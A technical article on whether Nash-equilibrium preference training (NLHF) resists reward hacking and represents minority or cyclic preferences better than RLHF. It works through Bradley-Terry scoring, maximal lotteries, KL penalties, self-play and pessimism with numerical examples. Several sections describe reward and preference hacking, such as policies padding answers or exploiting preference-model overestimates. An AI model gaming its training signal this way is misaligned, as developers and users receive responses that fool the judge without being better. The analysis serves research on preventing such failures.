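# Whether Nash-equilibrium preference objectives reduce reward hacking or represent minority preferences

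## Preference games, equilibria and overoptimization

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons of their responses. The usual method converts those comparisons into one score per response and trains the model to score highly. NLHF instead trains it toward a policy (the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt) that no other policy beats more than half the time in head-to-head comparison. Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and made two claims for it. The first is that optimizing preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing the intended job. However, the comparisons that guide training also come from a learned model, and hard training can exploit that model's errors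 as it exploits a score's. The second claim is that where people disagree, the solution can divide its probability among several responses, as the paper illustrates with a population of three annotator types, and so reflect the diversity of opinion better than one top-scoring answer. But the solution puts all its probability on one response if a majority prefers it to each alternative, and when it does mix responses, each user still gets a single answer drawn at random.

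### Comparisons, scores and the KL penalty

The raw data are pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and marks the one they prefer. Annotators disagree, so the labels on a pair estimate P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard pipeline, developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a learned function r(x, y) that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score. They typically use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring y to y′ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). Under this assumption, equal scores mean an even split between annotators, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. Developers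 fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

The second stage trains the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ)

where μ is the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y)/μ(y). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away, and the weight τ sets the price of moving. For a single prompt the best policy has a closed form: π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in behaviour. With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.3 between two responses multiplies their relative odds by about 20.

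### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent split opinion and has to resolve it into one ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alignment as a voting problem, presents a theorem on how it does this. If comparisons are unlimited and every response can take any score, the fitted model ranks responses exactly by Borda score, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative.

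The proof starts from the best fit, where slightly raising or lowering the score of y cannot improve the likelihood. This is true only if the model's predicted average win rate for y equals the actual one, which is the Borda score. The predicted win rate rises with the score of y, so the scores and the Borda scores must give the same order.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, then B, then C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If all pairs are equally common in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, and the reward model's fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

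Whether that is a fault depends on the goal. Nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. Borda scoring favours widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, as Halpern and colleagues explain, but critics reply that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives annotators saw, which advocates of NLHF cite as a flaw of reward models. B leads because it wins every comparison with C. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A would overtake B even with every annotator's preferences unchanged.

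Real reward models depart from the theorem in at least two ways. Developers often replace split labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this makes the procedure equivalent to Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Copeland's rule would put A first in the example. A real reward model also has to score all responses with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that when scores are linear in fixed features of the response, the fitted model can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. "Borda" therefore describes an idealized reward model correctly, but describes the models that developers train only approximately.

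### The preference game

NLHF uses the pairwise probabilities without the scores. It starts from a preference model, a learned function that takes two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. To build theirs, Munos and colleagues prompted a language model to say which of two summaries was better, converted one of its output values to a probability, and trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Its agreement with human labels on held-out comparisons peaked at about 78%, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. This small difference gives little sign that the Bradley-Terry assumption reduced accuracy much on this task.

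The preference model defines the preference game. Two players each pick a policy, each policy produces a response, and each player's payoff is the probability that its own response is preferred. The payoffs always add up to 1. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the first player's payoff, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two policies produce. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case:

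π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists when the set of responses is finite, because the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. By the theorem, the highest win rate one player can guarantee, v, is also the lowest to which the other player can hold it. Since the game is symmetric, the other player can also guarantee v, which leaves the first with 1 − v. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. When both players adopt the equilibrium policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

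Sometimes the equilibrium is a single response. In the electorate above, A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response head-to-head. A policy that answers B or C against a player who always answers A wins only 40% of the time, so any policy that sometimes does this has an overall win rate below one half. The equilibrium policy therefore always answers A. The reward model ranked B first, so the two methods can disagree even when the majority's preferences form a consistent order.

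In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice can be beaten, and only a player who picks each option a third of the time cannot be exploited. Majority preferences can have the same structure, even when each individual is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, relabelled here, one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which forms a majority cycle. Any policy that always gives the same response therefore loses two comparisons in three to some other response. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, a policy that gives positive probability to several responses to the same prompt. Here it gives each response a probability of one third, so every opponent wins against it exactly half the time.

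No reward model can represent cyclic preferences, because its scores rank all responses in a single order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason theorists turned to preference games, and credits a paper by Wang, Liu and Jin with posing the problem first.

The weights in a mixed solution depend on the majority margins and need not follow popularity. Take 30 annotators for each of the three rankings in the cycle and add 10 who rank C first, then B, then A. C is now the favourite of 40 people, and A and B of 30 each. A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 60 to 40, and C beats A 70 to 30. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets a quarter, B a half and C a quarter. The ten extra supporters of C lowered its probability from a third to a quarter because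 their votes weakened A, the only response that beats B.

Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, knew this solution long before language models and call it a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras and to Fishburn's systematic treatment, and note that others rediscovered it under names such as the "von Neumann winner". For a fixed prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy and the maximal lottery are the same, so older results on maximal lotteries apply directly to NLHF. For example, a strict Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other outright, gets all the probability.

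### What a penalty on both players changes

In practice NLHF has a KL penalty too. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it: the preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. They charge both players, so that the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ)

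The first player's payoff falls as its own policy moves away from the reference policy and rises as its opponent's does. The game remains symmetric, and the penalty makes the equilibrium unique, which it need not be otherwise. For example, if annotators split evenly on every pair, every policy is an equilibrium without the penalty, but only the reference policy is with it, because moving away from the reference incurs a penalty without improving the win rate. The general proof also uses the fact that the preference term is linear in a player's policy, so several policies can be equally good responses to an opponent, while the KL term is strictly convex, so adding it leaves only one best response.

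The penalized equilibrium has a form close to the RLHF solution, with the probability of beating the equilibrium policy in place of the reward: π*(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). Every response that the reference policy could produce therefore keeps some probability, so even a Condorcet winner no longer gets all of it. The table shows the result for the 60/40 electorate, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third.

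| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| RLHF policy, with penalty | 4.5% | 95.5% | about 0% |
| Equilibrium policy, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equilibrium policy, with penalty | 64% | 31% | 5% |

The spread in the last row comes from the reference policy and not from the 40 dissenters alone. It shrinks as the penalty does. At τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues chose for their own NLHF runs, A would take all but a few millionths of the probability. (The same τ does not mean the same strength in the two methods, because scores can be arbitrarily far apart while preference probabilities stay between 0 and 1.)

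Staying near a reference policy can make the two objectives favor different policies even where the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues take three responses with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that pick the first response exactly twice as often as the second. This rigid constraint stands in for a strong penalty on departing from the reference policy. The policy with the highest average score mixes the first two responses and never gives the third. It averages 0.73 (log 9 divided by 3), compared with 0.69 (log 2) for always giving the third. Yet annotators would prefer the third response to a draw from that mixture 50 times in 99. The objectives disagree because the average score counts the full margin between responses, however large, while a win probability cannot exceed 1.

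### One step of training

A language model has far too many possible responses for the game to be written out in full, so training approaches the equilibrium by sampling.

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample a response y from the current policy.
3. Sample another response y′ from an opponent policy.
4. Ask the preference model for P(y ≻ y′ | x) and use it as the reward.
5. Adjust the current policy so that y becomes more likely if the reward, less one half and less the penalty term τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)), is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

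For example, if the preference model returns 0.7, the current policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to produce y, and τ is 0.008, then the adjustment has a weight of 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.0055, or about 0.19. The only structural difference from RLHF is that the reward for a response depends on the opponent's response.

Choosing the policy's opponent is difficult. If the policy plays against an exact copy of itself, it may cycle around the equilibrium without converging, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks the move that beats the opponent's last one. If it plays only against the fixed reference policy, it learns to beat that opponent but may lose to others. Fictitious play, the classical remedy, has each player respond to the whole history of its opponent's strategies, but this would require storing and sampling from many copies of a large model.

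Munos and colleagues propose two opponents that require less computation. In Nash-MD (for mirror descent, the optimization method behind it), the opponent is a blend of the current policy π and the reference policy μ, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β. Setting β to 0 gives pure self-play, and setting it to 1 gives the fixed opponent. The exact blend over whole responses requires too much computation, so the implementation blends the two models' predictions one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, which yields a somewhat different distribution. In Nash-EMA, the opponent is a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. Munos and colleagues offer this as a first-order approximation to averaging the past policies' behaviour.

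If the policy is stored as a table of probabilities and each Nash-MD update is computed exactly, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is provably at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This means the final policy converges, not just the average of the policies along the way. With τ at 0.008, however, the bound does not fall to 1 until about 125,000 steps, and the reported runs had 10,000. Those runs also used a neural network and took a single gradient step where the theorem assumes an exact solution. Language models trained with NLHF may therefore not reach the equilibrium policy, and results about the equilibrium need not hold for them.

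### Overoptimization

Both pipelines train against a learned proxy for human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes overoptimization as a pattern in which too much optimization pressure keeps raising the proxy's score while actual quality levels off and eventually declines. The behaviour behind this pattern is reward hacking, in which training shifts probability toward responses that the proxy rates highly but that are worse by the true objective. For example, annotators tend to prefer longer answers, reward models learn this correlation, and policies trained on those reward models pad their answers without adding content.

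Early in training, the proxy reward and true response quality usually rise together, since a decent proxy scores most ordinary responses correctly. They diverge when the policy starts producing kinds of responses that were rare in the comparison data, where the proxy is less reliable. A KL penalty is commonly used to limit this divergence by keeping the policy near familiar responses. Wang and colleagues report that the gap grows predictably with the strength of optimization, and that it also appears in methods such as direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

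In NLHF, overoptimization would mean that a policy's win rate, as estimated by the preference model, keeps rising while its win rate among real annotators stalls or falls. Munos and colleagues raised this possibility, which they called "preference hacking", when discussing a policy trained solely to beat the fixed reference policy. PaLM 2 Large, a larger model acting as judge, preferred this policy to the reference policy in 94% of comparisons but to the RLHF policy in only 15%. Munos and colleagues suspected that the policy had adapted too closely to the preference model by overfitting to its one opponent. Overfitting is more plausible than hacking, because the preference model used in training also rated this policy well below the RLHF policy, at 17% with the KL penalty included, and so did not wrongly favor it in that comparison.

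## The case that an equilibrium objective resists overoptimization

Munos and colleagues make their claim about reward hacking in a single sentence of their literature review and give no mechanism there. Their experiments do not test the claim, because they compare only finished policies. A test would follow a policy through training and check whether independent judges keep agreeing with the preference model as the policy's estimated win rate rises.

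One version of NLHF resists overoptimization almost by construction. Munos and colleagues describe a variant with no preference model, in which annotators compare each pair of responses as soon as the policies produce it and their choice serves as the reward. A policy trained this way has no learned proxy to exploit, though it could still learn to mislead the annotators. But this variant needs annotators at every training step, and Munos and colleagues used a learned preference model in their own runs. Defenders of the equilibrium objective therefore have to explain why a policy would exploit that model less than it would exploit a reward model. They can point to what the preference model learns, the ceiling on its output, the opponent that improves with the policy, and the KL penalty on both players.

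### What the preference model learns

A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, because a learned reward can fit the comparison data well and still be a bad target for optimization. NLHF avoids one source of misspecification because it doesn't assume that a single score per response can account for every comparison.

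As the 60/40 electorate showed, this assumption makes a reward model depend on which responses the annotators compared. In that example, the reward model predicted that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% do. If B becomes more common in the data, A's actual average win rate moves towards 60%, while the rate predicted by the old scores moves towards 42%, so refitting changes the scores. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, some change in how often each response appears will change the gaps between scores, even if the annotators and the set of responses stay the same.

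A preference model takes both responses as input, so its best estimate for a pair is the share of annotators who prefer one to the other, however often the pair appears. This matters for overoptimization because training changes which responses appear. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses measures how well an answer does against those responses, which is the wrong comparison once the policy has improved. Munos and colleagues also expect that developers who collect new comparisons after each round of training could keep a preference model and add the new data to it, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model each time.

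The argument assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them. It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model does not hold exactly, because if it did, the correct scores would not depend on sampling either. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, a preference model's accuracy on a given pair still varies with the number of nearby comparisons in its training data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that the data do not directly constrain the model outside the region they cover. Switching to a preference model therefore keeps the correct target from shifting during training, but it does not remove errors in estimating it.

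### A ceiling on the payoff

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins with probability p has a score advantage of log(p/(1 − p)). This advantage is 2.9 at a win probability of 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. If a response wins all of its comparisons, even if there are only a few, its best-fitting score is infinite. A separately trained reward model usually learns a far more moderate score. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, and Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that it may therefore depart too far from the reference policy and settle on a single response.

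Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method, which Calandriello and colleagues call identity policy optimisation (IPO), maximizes the win probability itself against a fixed opponent, minus a KL penalty. Raising a win probability from 0.95 to 0.999 then adds 0.049 to the objective before the penalty, whereas the score would have risen by 4.

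A ceiling matters even more when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from.

Suppose, for example, that a response from the reference policy has an error larger than R with probability 1/R². One response in a trillion then has an error of more than a million, and the average error among such responses is two million. A policy that gives these responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has an average reward about two thousand higher. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02, so no ordinary penalty would outweigh this gain. If the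 payoff were a win probability, the same change could raise it by at most 0.001.

The theorem concerns rewards, but its bad case cannot arise with win probabilities, because an error that never exceeds 1 cannot be heavy-tailed. Its good case, in which lighter-tailed errors allow optimization to reach high true utility, is harder to apply to win probabilities. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result, adds the condition that the error must be independent of true utility. Padding violates this condition if longer answers are worse but receive inflated ratings.

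The ceiling is not unique to NLHF. A developer could pass a reward model's scores through a logistic function before training on them, and IPO has a ceiling without seeking an equilibrium. A ceiling also doesn't prevent a policy from making a small undeserved gain on every prompt, which is how padding usually works.

### An opponent that improves

The reward in NLHF also changes as the policy improves. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with self-play preference optimization (SPO), an algorithm that rewards a response by its win rate against responses from the current policy. Early in training, a response can earn a high reward by beating weak answers. The policy soon stops producing weak answers, and from then on a response is rewarded only for beating good ones.

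In a constructed example, annotators compare a good answer A, a padded version of it H, and a weak answer C. They prefer A to H with probability 0.55, A to C with probability 0.70 and H to C with probability 0.95. If the three answers are equally common and each scores 0.5 against itself, their Borda scores (average win probabilities) are 0.583 for A, 0.633 for H and 0.283 for C. A policy that maximizes a reward model fitted to these comparisons picks H, because H beats C by a much wider margin than A does. The equilibrium policy picks A, which beats both alternatives head-to-head.

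IPO would also favour H if its opponent gave the three answers equally often, because its payoff would then be the Borda score. The ceiling on the payoff therefore does not solve this problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows why by writing the IPO objective with the opponent's distribution and the reference policy as separate inputs. The KL penalty controls distance from the reference policy, while the opponent's distribution determines how much a win over each answer counts.

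In the example, A's average win rate exceeds H's by 0.05 − 0.30c, where c is the share of C among the opponent's responses. A's reward therefore exceeds H's once c falls below one sixth. The table shows a simple training process with no KL penalty. Each step multiplies each response's probability by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. One version updates the opponent to match the current policy, and the other uses the Borda scores above as a fixed reward.

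| Steps | A, updated opponent | H, updated opponent | A, fixed reward | H, fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 7 | 47% | 48% | 39% | 56% |
| 50 | 89% | 11% | 8% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

Even with the updated opponent, H leads for the first seven steps. A developer who stopped training there would get slightly more padding than good answers.

This is the strongest of the four arguments, but the example contains no error for a policy to exploit. The 95% of annotators who prefer H to C may be right, since a padded answer can be much better than a weak one. H wins under the fixed reward because the comparison set includes too many weak answers. The equilibrium corrects for that only if the preference model judges A against H correctly. If a bias towards length raised H's estimated win rate against A from 0.45 to above 0.5, H would beat both alternatives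 and the equilibrium policy would always produce H.

RLHF can also capture part of the benefit. Swamy and colleagues note that a reward-based method may behave much like SPO if developers keep collecting comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model often enough. They compared such a method with SPO on simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot. When they froze the reward model partway through training, performance consistently declined. This supports the view that an outdated signal hurts performance, but refitting the reward model is a remedy as well as SPO.

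Swamy and colleagues describe SPO as robust to preferences that are intransitive (forming cycles), non-Markovian (depending on a whole sequence of actions rather than on each step separately), or noisy. With cyclic preferences over three options, SPO came very close to the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-based policy typically settled on a single option. In the non-Markovian task, the agent had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the last quarter of the run below a limit. SPO consistently learned to do this, while the reward-based method often struggled.

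The results with noisy labels are weaker. When Swamy and colleagues flipped preference labels at random, SPO matched the reward-based method in some environments but did noticeably worse in others. They had expected SPO to be less robust to this noise because fitting a reward model averages out random mistakes across many comparisons, while SPO uses each label directly. They suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

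None of these tests measures resistance to overoptimization. A simulated annotator answered SPO's queries throughout training, so the policy had no learned preference model to exploit. Swamy and colleagues leave uncertainty in learned preferences to future work, and they did not train language models. Their paper uses "robust" to mean able to handle awkward preferences, which is different from being able to handle a systematically wrong judge.

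### A penalty on both players

A preference model compares pairs of responses, so its estimates are reliable only when both responses are familiar. Penalizing only the policy would let the opponent produce unfamiliar responses, and the equilibrium policy would have to do well against them even where the preference model had little basis for its estimates. The second penalty discourages the opponent from producing such responses. It affects the policy only indirectly, because for any given opponent it adds the same amount to the policy's payoff whatever the policy does. To that extent, the double penalty gives NLHF the protection that RLHF gets from a single penalty.

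Combined with the ceiling on win probabilities, however, the penalty gives a guarantee that RLHF lacks. No opponent can get more than one half against the equilibrium policy in the penalized game, and this includes the reference policy, which pays no penalty itself. Hence

P(μ ≻ π*) + τ · KL(π* ‖ μ) ≤ 1/2

and since a win probability cannot be negative, the equilibrium policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 1/(2τ). No similar limit holds for every reward model, because a large enough score can outweigh any fixed penalty.

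The strength of the guarantee depends on τ. When τ is 0.1, the divergence cannot exceed 5, so the equilibrium policy's responses are, on (geometric) average, at most about 150 times as likely as under the reference policy. Munos and colleagues selected a τ of 0.008 from a sweep of values between 0.005 and 0.02. At that value the limit is 62.5 and the factor is about 10^27, so the guarantee rules out very little.

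### The summarization experiment

The experiment in the original proposal allows a rough check on these arguments, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Munos and colleagues started every policy from the same supervised model, trained on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, and also used that model as the reference policy. The preference model and the reward model each had about 3 billion parameters. They used PaLM 2 Large to compare the finished policies, with 2,000 samples for each pair and a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

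The RLHF policy was a strong baseline, since PaLM 2 preferred it to the reference policy 99% of the time. The table shows how often each judge preferred the NLHF policies to the RLHF policy. β is the weight of the reference policy in the Nash-MD opponent. The training preference model's figures include the KL terms from the penalized game.

| Opponent during training | Training preference model | PaLM 2 Large |
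|---|---|---|
| Current policy (β = 0) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| β = 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| β = 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| β = 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| β = 0.625 | 45.0% | 43.6% |
| β = 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| Reference policy (β = 1) | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The best NLHF policy clearly beat RLHF, with a win rate of 59.8%. But that policy was the best of several settings as ranked by the same judge, which inflates its win rate, and the policy at the neighbouring setting, β = 0.25, was not statistically distinguishable from RLHF. The final policies of the two Nash-EMA runs both lost to RLHF, with win rates of 46.8% and 32.0%.

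The results fit the argument about opponents that improve during training. PaLM 2 preferred the self-play policy over the policy trained against the fixed reference policy in 79% of comparisons, and preferred the β = 0.125 policy over it in 84%. Munos and colleagues suspected that the fixed-opponent policy was weaker because of overfitting, but the ceiling on win probabilities may also help explain the result. Once that policy beat the reference policy 94% of the time, further improvement could raise its win rate by at most six points. When the opponent is weak and fixed, the ceiling can limit real improvement as well as exploitation.

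The difference between the two judges gives the claim less support. The training preference model favoured self-play over RLHF by 25 points more than PaLM 2 did, and the gap for the best policy was 17 points. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, because training raises a policy's standing with the model that supplies the signal more than with an outside judge. But the KL terms favour whichever policy stayed closer to the reference policy, so they may account for part of the gap. The two judges may also apply different criteria to summaries.

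The figures also do not show whether RLHF would have fared any better. The NLHF policies trained against one of the two judges, while the RLHF policy trained against a separate reward model. Munos and colleagues do not report how far that reward model overrated the RLHF policy. They caution that differences in quality between the two learned models make a fair comparison difficult, and they present the experiment as evidence that NLHF can work in practice, without claiming it is superior.

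## The case that a preference model can be exploited like a reward model

NLHF solves the game that its preference model defines, and annotators have no further say once they have supplied the training labels. The equilibrium's guarantee is therefore about estimates: by the preference model's figures, no other policy wins more than half the time. How the policy fares with real annotators depends on the errors in those figures. Write P̂ for the learned win probability and P for the true one. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy π* satisfies, against any opponent π,

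P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − E[P̂(y ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)]

where y comes from π* and y′ from π. If the model is within 5 percentage points of the truth on every pair, annotators will prefer the equilibrium policy at least 45% of the time. A small error on the annotators' own comparisons gives no such assurance, because the average in the formula runs over the responses that the two policies produce. Preference hacking is what happens when training moves the policy towards responses for which that average is large.

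### Two over-rated responses

Suppose a poor response, H, wins only 10% of its comparisons with each of two other responses, A and B, but the learned estimates overrate it. To compare the two objectives fairly, we give both the same estimates. NLHF solves the game that the estimates define, while RLHF fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, with all pairs equally common.

In the first case, H has an estimated win probability of 0.55 against both A and B, and A has one of 0.60 against B. H has the highest Borda score and is also the apparent Condorcet winner, so it is optimal under both objectives. However, annotators who compared H with A would pick A nine times in ten.

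In the second case, H's estimated probability of beating each rival is only 0.51, while A beats B with probability 0.90. Reward maximization now correctly picks A, because A's large margin over B outweighs its narrow estimated loss to H. The equilibrium policy always answers H, because beating every rival with probability above one half makes H a Condorcet winner, so 0.51 has the same effect as 0.99.

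| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: Borda score | 0.517 | 0.450 | 0.533 |
| First case: equilibrium policy, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second case: Borda score | 0.630 | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Second case: equilibrium policy, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second case: equilibrium policy, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Second case: equilibrium policy, τ = 0.008 | 22% | about 0% | 78% |
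| Second case: RLHF policy, τ = 0.1 | 99.5% | about 0% | 0.5% |

In both cases, the equilibrium tolerates less error than reward maximization does. Let a be the estimated probability that A beats B, and let H have the same estimated win rate h against both. Reward maximization picks H only if h exceeds (1 + a)/3, which is 0.533 in the first case and 0.633 in the second. The equilibrium switches to H at 0.5 in both, so when h is between the two thresholds, only the equilibrium wrongly picks H.

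A preference model with little information about a response may well return a probability close to 0.5 against every alternative, and a slight upward error then makes the response look unbeatable. Under reward maximization, the same response would get a middling score and lose to A.

The KL penalty reduces the problem, as the table shows for a reference policy that gives all three responses equal probability. When B has almost no probability, the penalty limits the odds of H against A to exp(0.01/τ), or about 3.5 to 1 at the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used. A lead of one percentage point therefore no longer gives H all the probability, but H still gets most of it.

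Other errors mislead reward maximization but don't affect the equilibrium, as in the earlier example where a response gained its score by beating a weak answer by a wide margin. The equilibrium is also somewhat protected against isolated mistakes, because the policy won't always answer H if the model correctly rates even one rival above it. For the policy to always answer H, the model must over-rate H against every serious competitor. Random errors on single pairs rarely produce that pattern, but a general bias, for instance towards length or a confident tone, shifts all of H's comparisons in the same direction.

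### Why errors gather where the policy goes

The fullest theoretical treatment of preference hacking is *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the fact that many preference functions can fit the recorded comparisons equally well but differ on texts the comparisons don't cover. A few thousand comparisons leave out nearly all the texts a language model could write.

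Training favors responses whose win rates the preference model overestimates. If it selected responses at random, unreliable estimates would do limited harm, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar responses would each win 30% of comparisons with the current policy, and the model's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 of the responses will have an estimated win rate above one half. Training makes those responses more likely, and the model overrates them by about 24 points on average, even though its average error over all 1,000 is zero.

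An opponent that improves during training does not correct this. The same preference model decides when the opponent wins, so the opponent can displace an over-rated response only with one that the model rates even higher, which may be a better answer or a more severely over-rated one. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the KL penalty is also a blunt remedy, because it measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the preference model is reliable on the responses the policy now produces. Setting the penalty high enough to prevent hacking also prevents real improvements.

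Formenti and colleagues go further and argue that general preference models can be more prone to hacking than reward models. In their toy setting, there are K responses, each pair has n labels, and the true preferences follow from a single score per response. An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair from that pair's n labels alone. A reward model estimates a response's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it, so random labeling mistakes largely cancel. The upper bound on the worst error is larger for the preference model by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses, 10 labels per pair and 95% confidence, their formulas give bounds of 0.78 for the preference model and 0.13 for the reward model.

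The argument shows a drawback of flexibility, but its setting favors reward models because it assumes that one score per response can correctly represent preferences. It also treats the preference model as a table with a separate entry for each pair, whereas a neural network generalizes from one comparison to similar ones. The bounds are upper limits on the errors and do not show their typical size. In the summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues, the preference model agreed with held-out labels slightly more often than the reward model did.

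Formenti and colleagues also tested whether optimization can find a preference model's errors. They trained two small language models against each other. The first wrote a response, and the second read it and wrote a rival response. The second was trained to make an ensemble of five preference models disagree about the pair, and the first was trained to keep that disagreement low. Another language model served as the "true" judge of which response was better. Pairs that the ensemble both disagreed about strongly and decided wrongly rose from 4.4% of the output before training to 9.6% after it, but the overall share of wrong decisions fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The search became better at finding one kind of error, but this is weaker evidence of how common errors become when a policy trains to win.

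### Pessimism and the response that nobody compared

If a single best-fitting model is untrustworthy, a developer can plan for all the models that fit. This is pessimism: optimizing against the least favourable preference function that is still consistent with the data. Gupta and colleagues collect into a set F every preference function whose loss on the data is within a fixed allowance of the best achievable loss, and choose the allowance large enough for F to contain the true function. The natural pessimistic version of NLHF then looks for the policy that solves

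max over π of min over π′ of min over p in F of p(π ≻ π′)

where p(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π under the preference function p. Gupta and colleagues show with three responses that this can go badly wrong.

Suppose there are three responses, A, B and U, and no KL penalty. The data show that annotators always prefer A to B. Nobody compared U with anything, so F allows any win rate between 0 and 1 for U against A and B. Always answering A has a guaranteed win rate of zero, even though it seems cautious, because the opponent can answer U and some function in F gives U a win rate of 1 against A.

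To find the best guarantee, consider two replies the opponent could make.

1. The opponent always answers U, under a preference function in which U beats everything. The policy then scores only when it also answers U, and its win rate is half its probability of U.
2. The opponent always answers A, under a preference function in which A beats everything. The policy's win rate is half its probability of A.

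The policy has to guard against both, and its probabilities of A and U cannot add up to more than 1. It does best by giving each a probability of one half, which guarantees a win rate of 0.25. The method is meant to keep the policy away from unreliable estimates, but here it puts half the probability on a response that the data contain no information about.

More unseen responses make it worse. By the same reasoning, with nine of them the pessimistic policy spreads its probability evenly over A and all nine, so it gives an unseen response 90% of the time and guarantees itself a win rate of only 0.05. If annotators would in fact always prefer A to the unseen responses, a policy that always answered A would beat it 95% of the time. In the original three-response game the figure is 75%. (Gupta and colleagues give 1/2 + γ/2 for that game, where γ is the true probability that A beats U. The formula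 should be 1/4 + γ/2, since half the time both policies answer A and tie. Their conclusion that the pessimistic policy can lose to always answering A still holds.)

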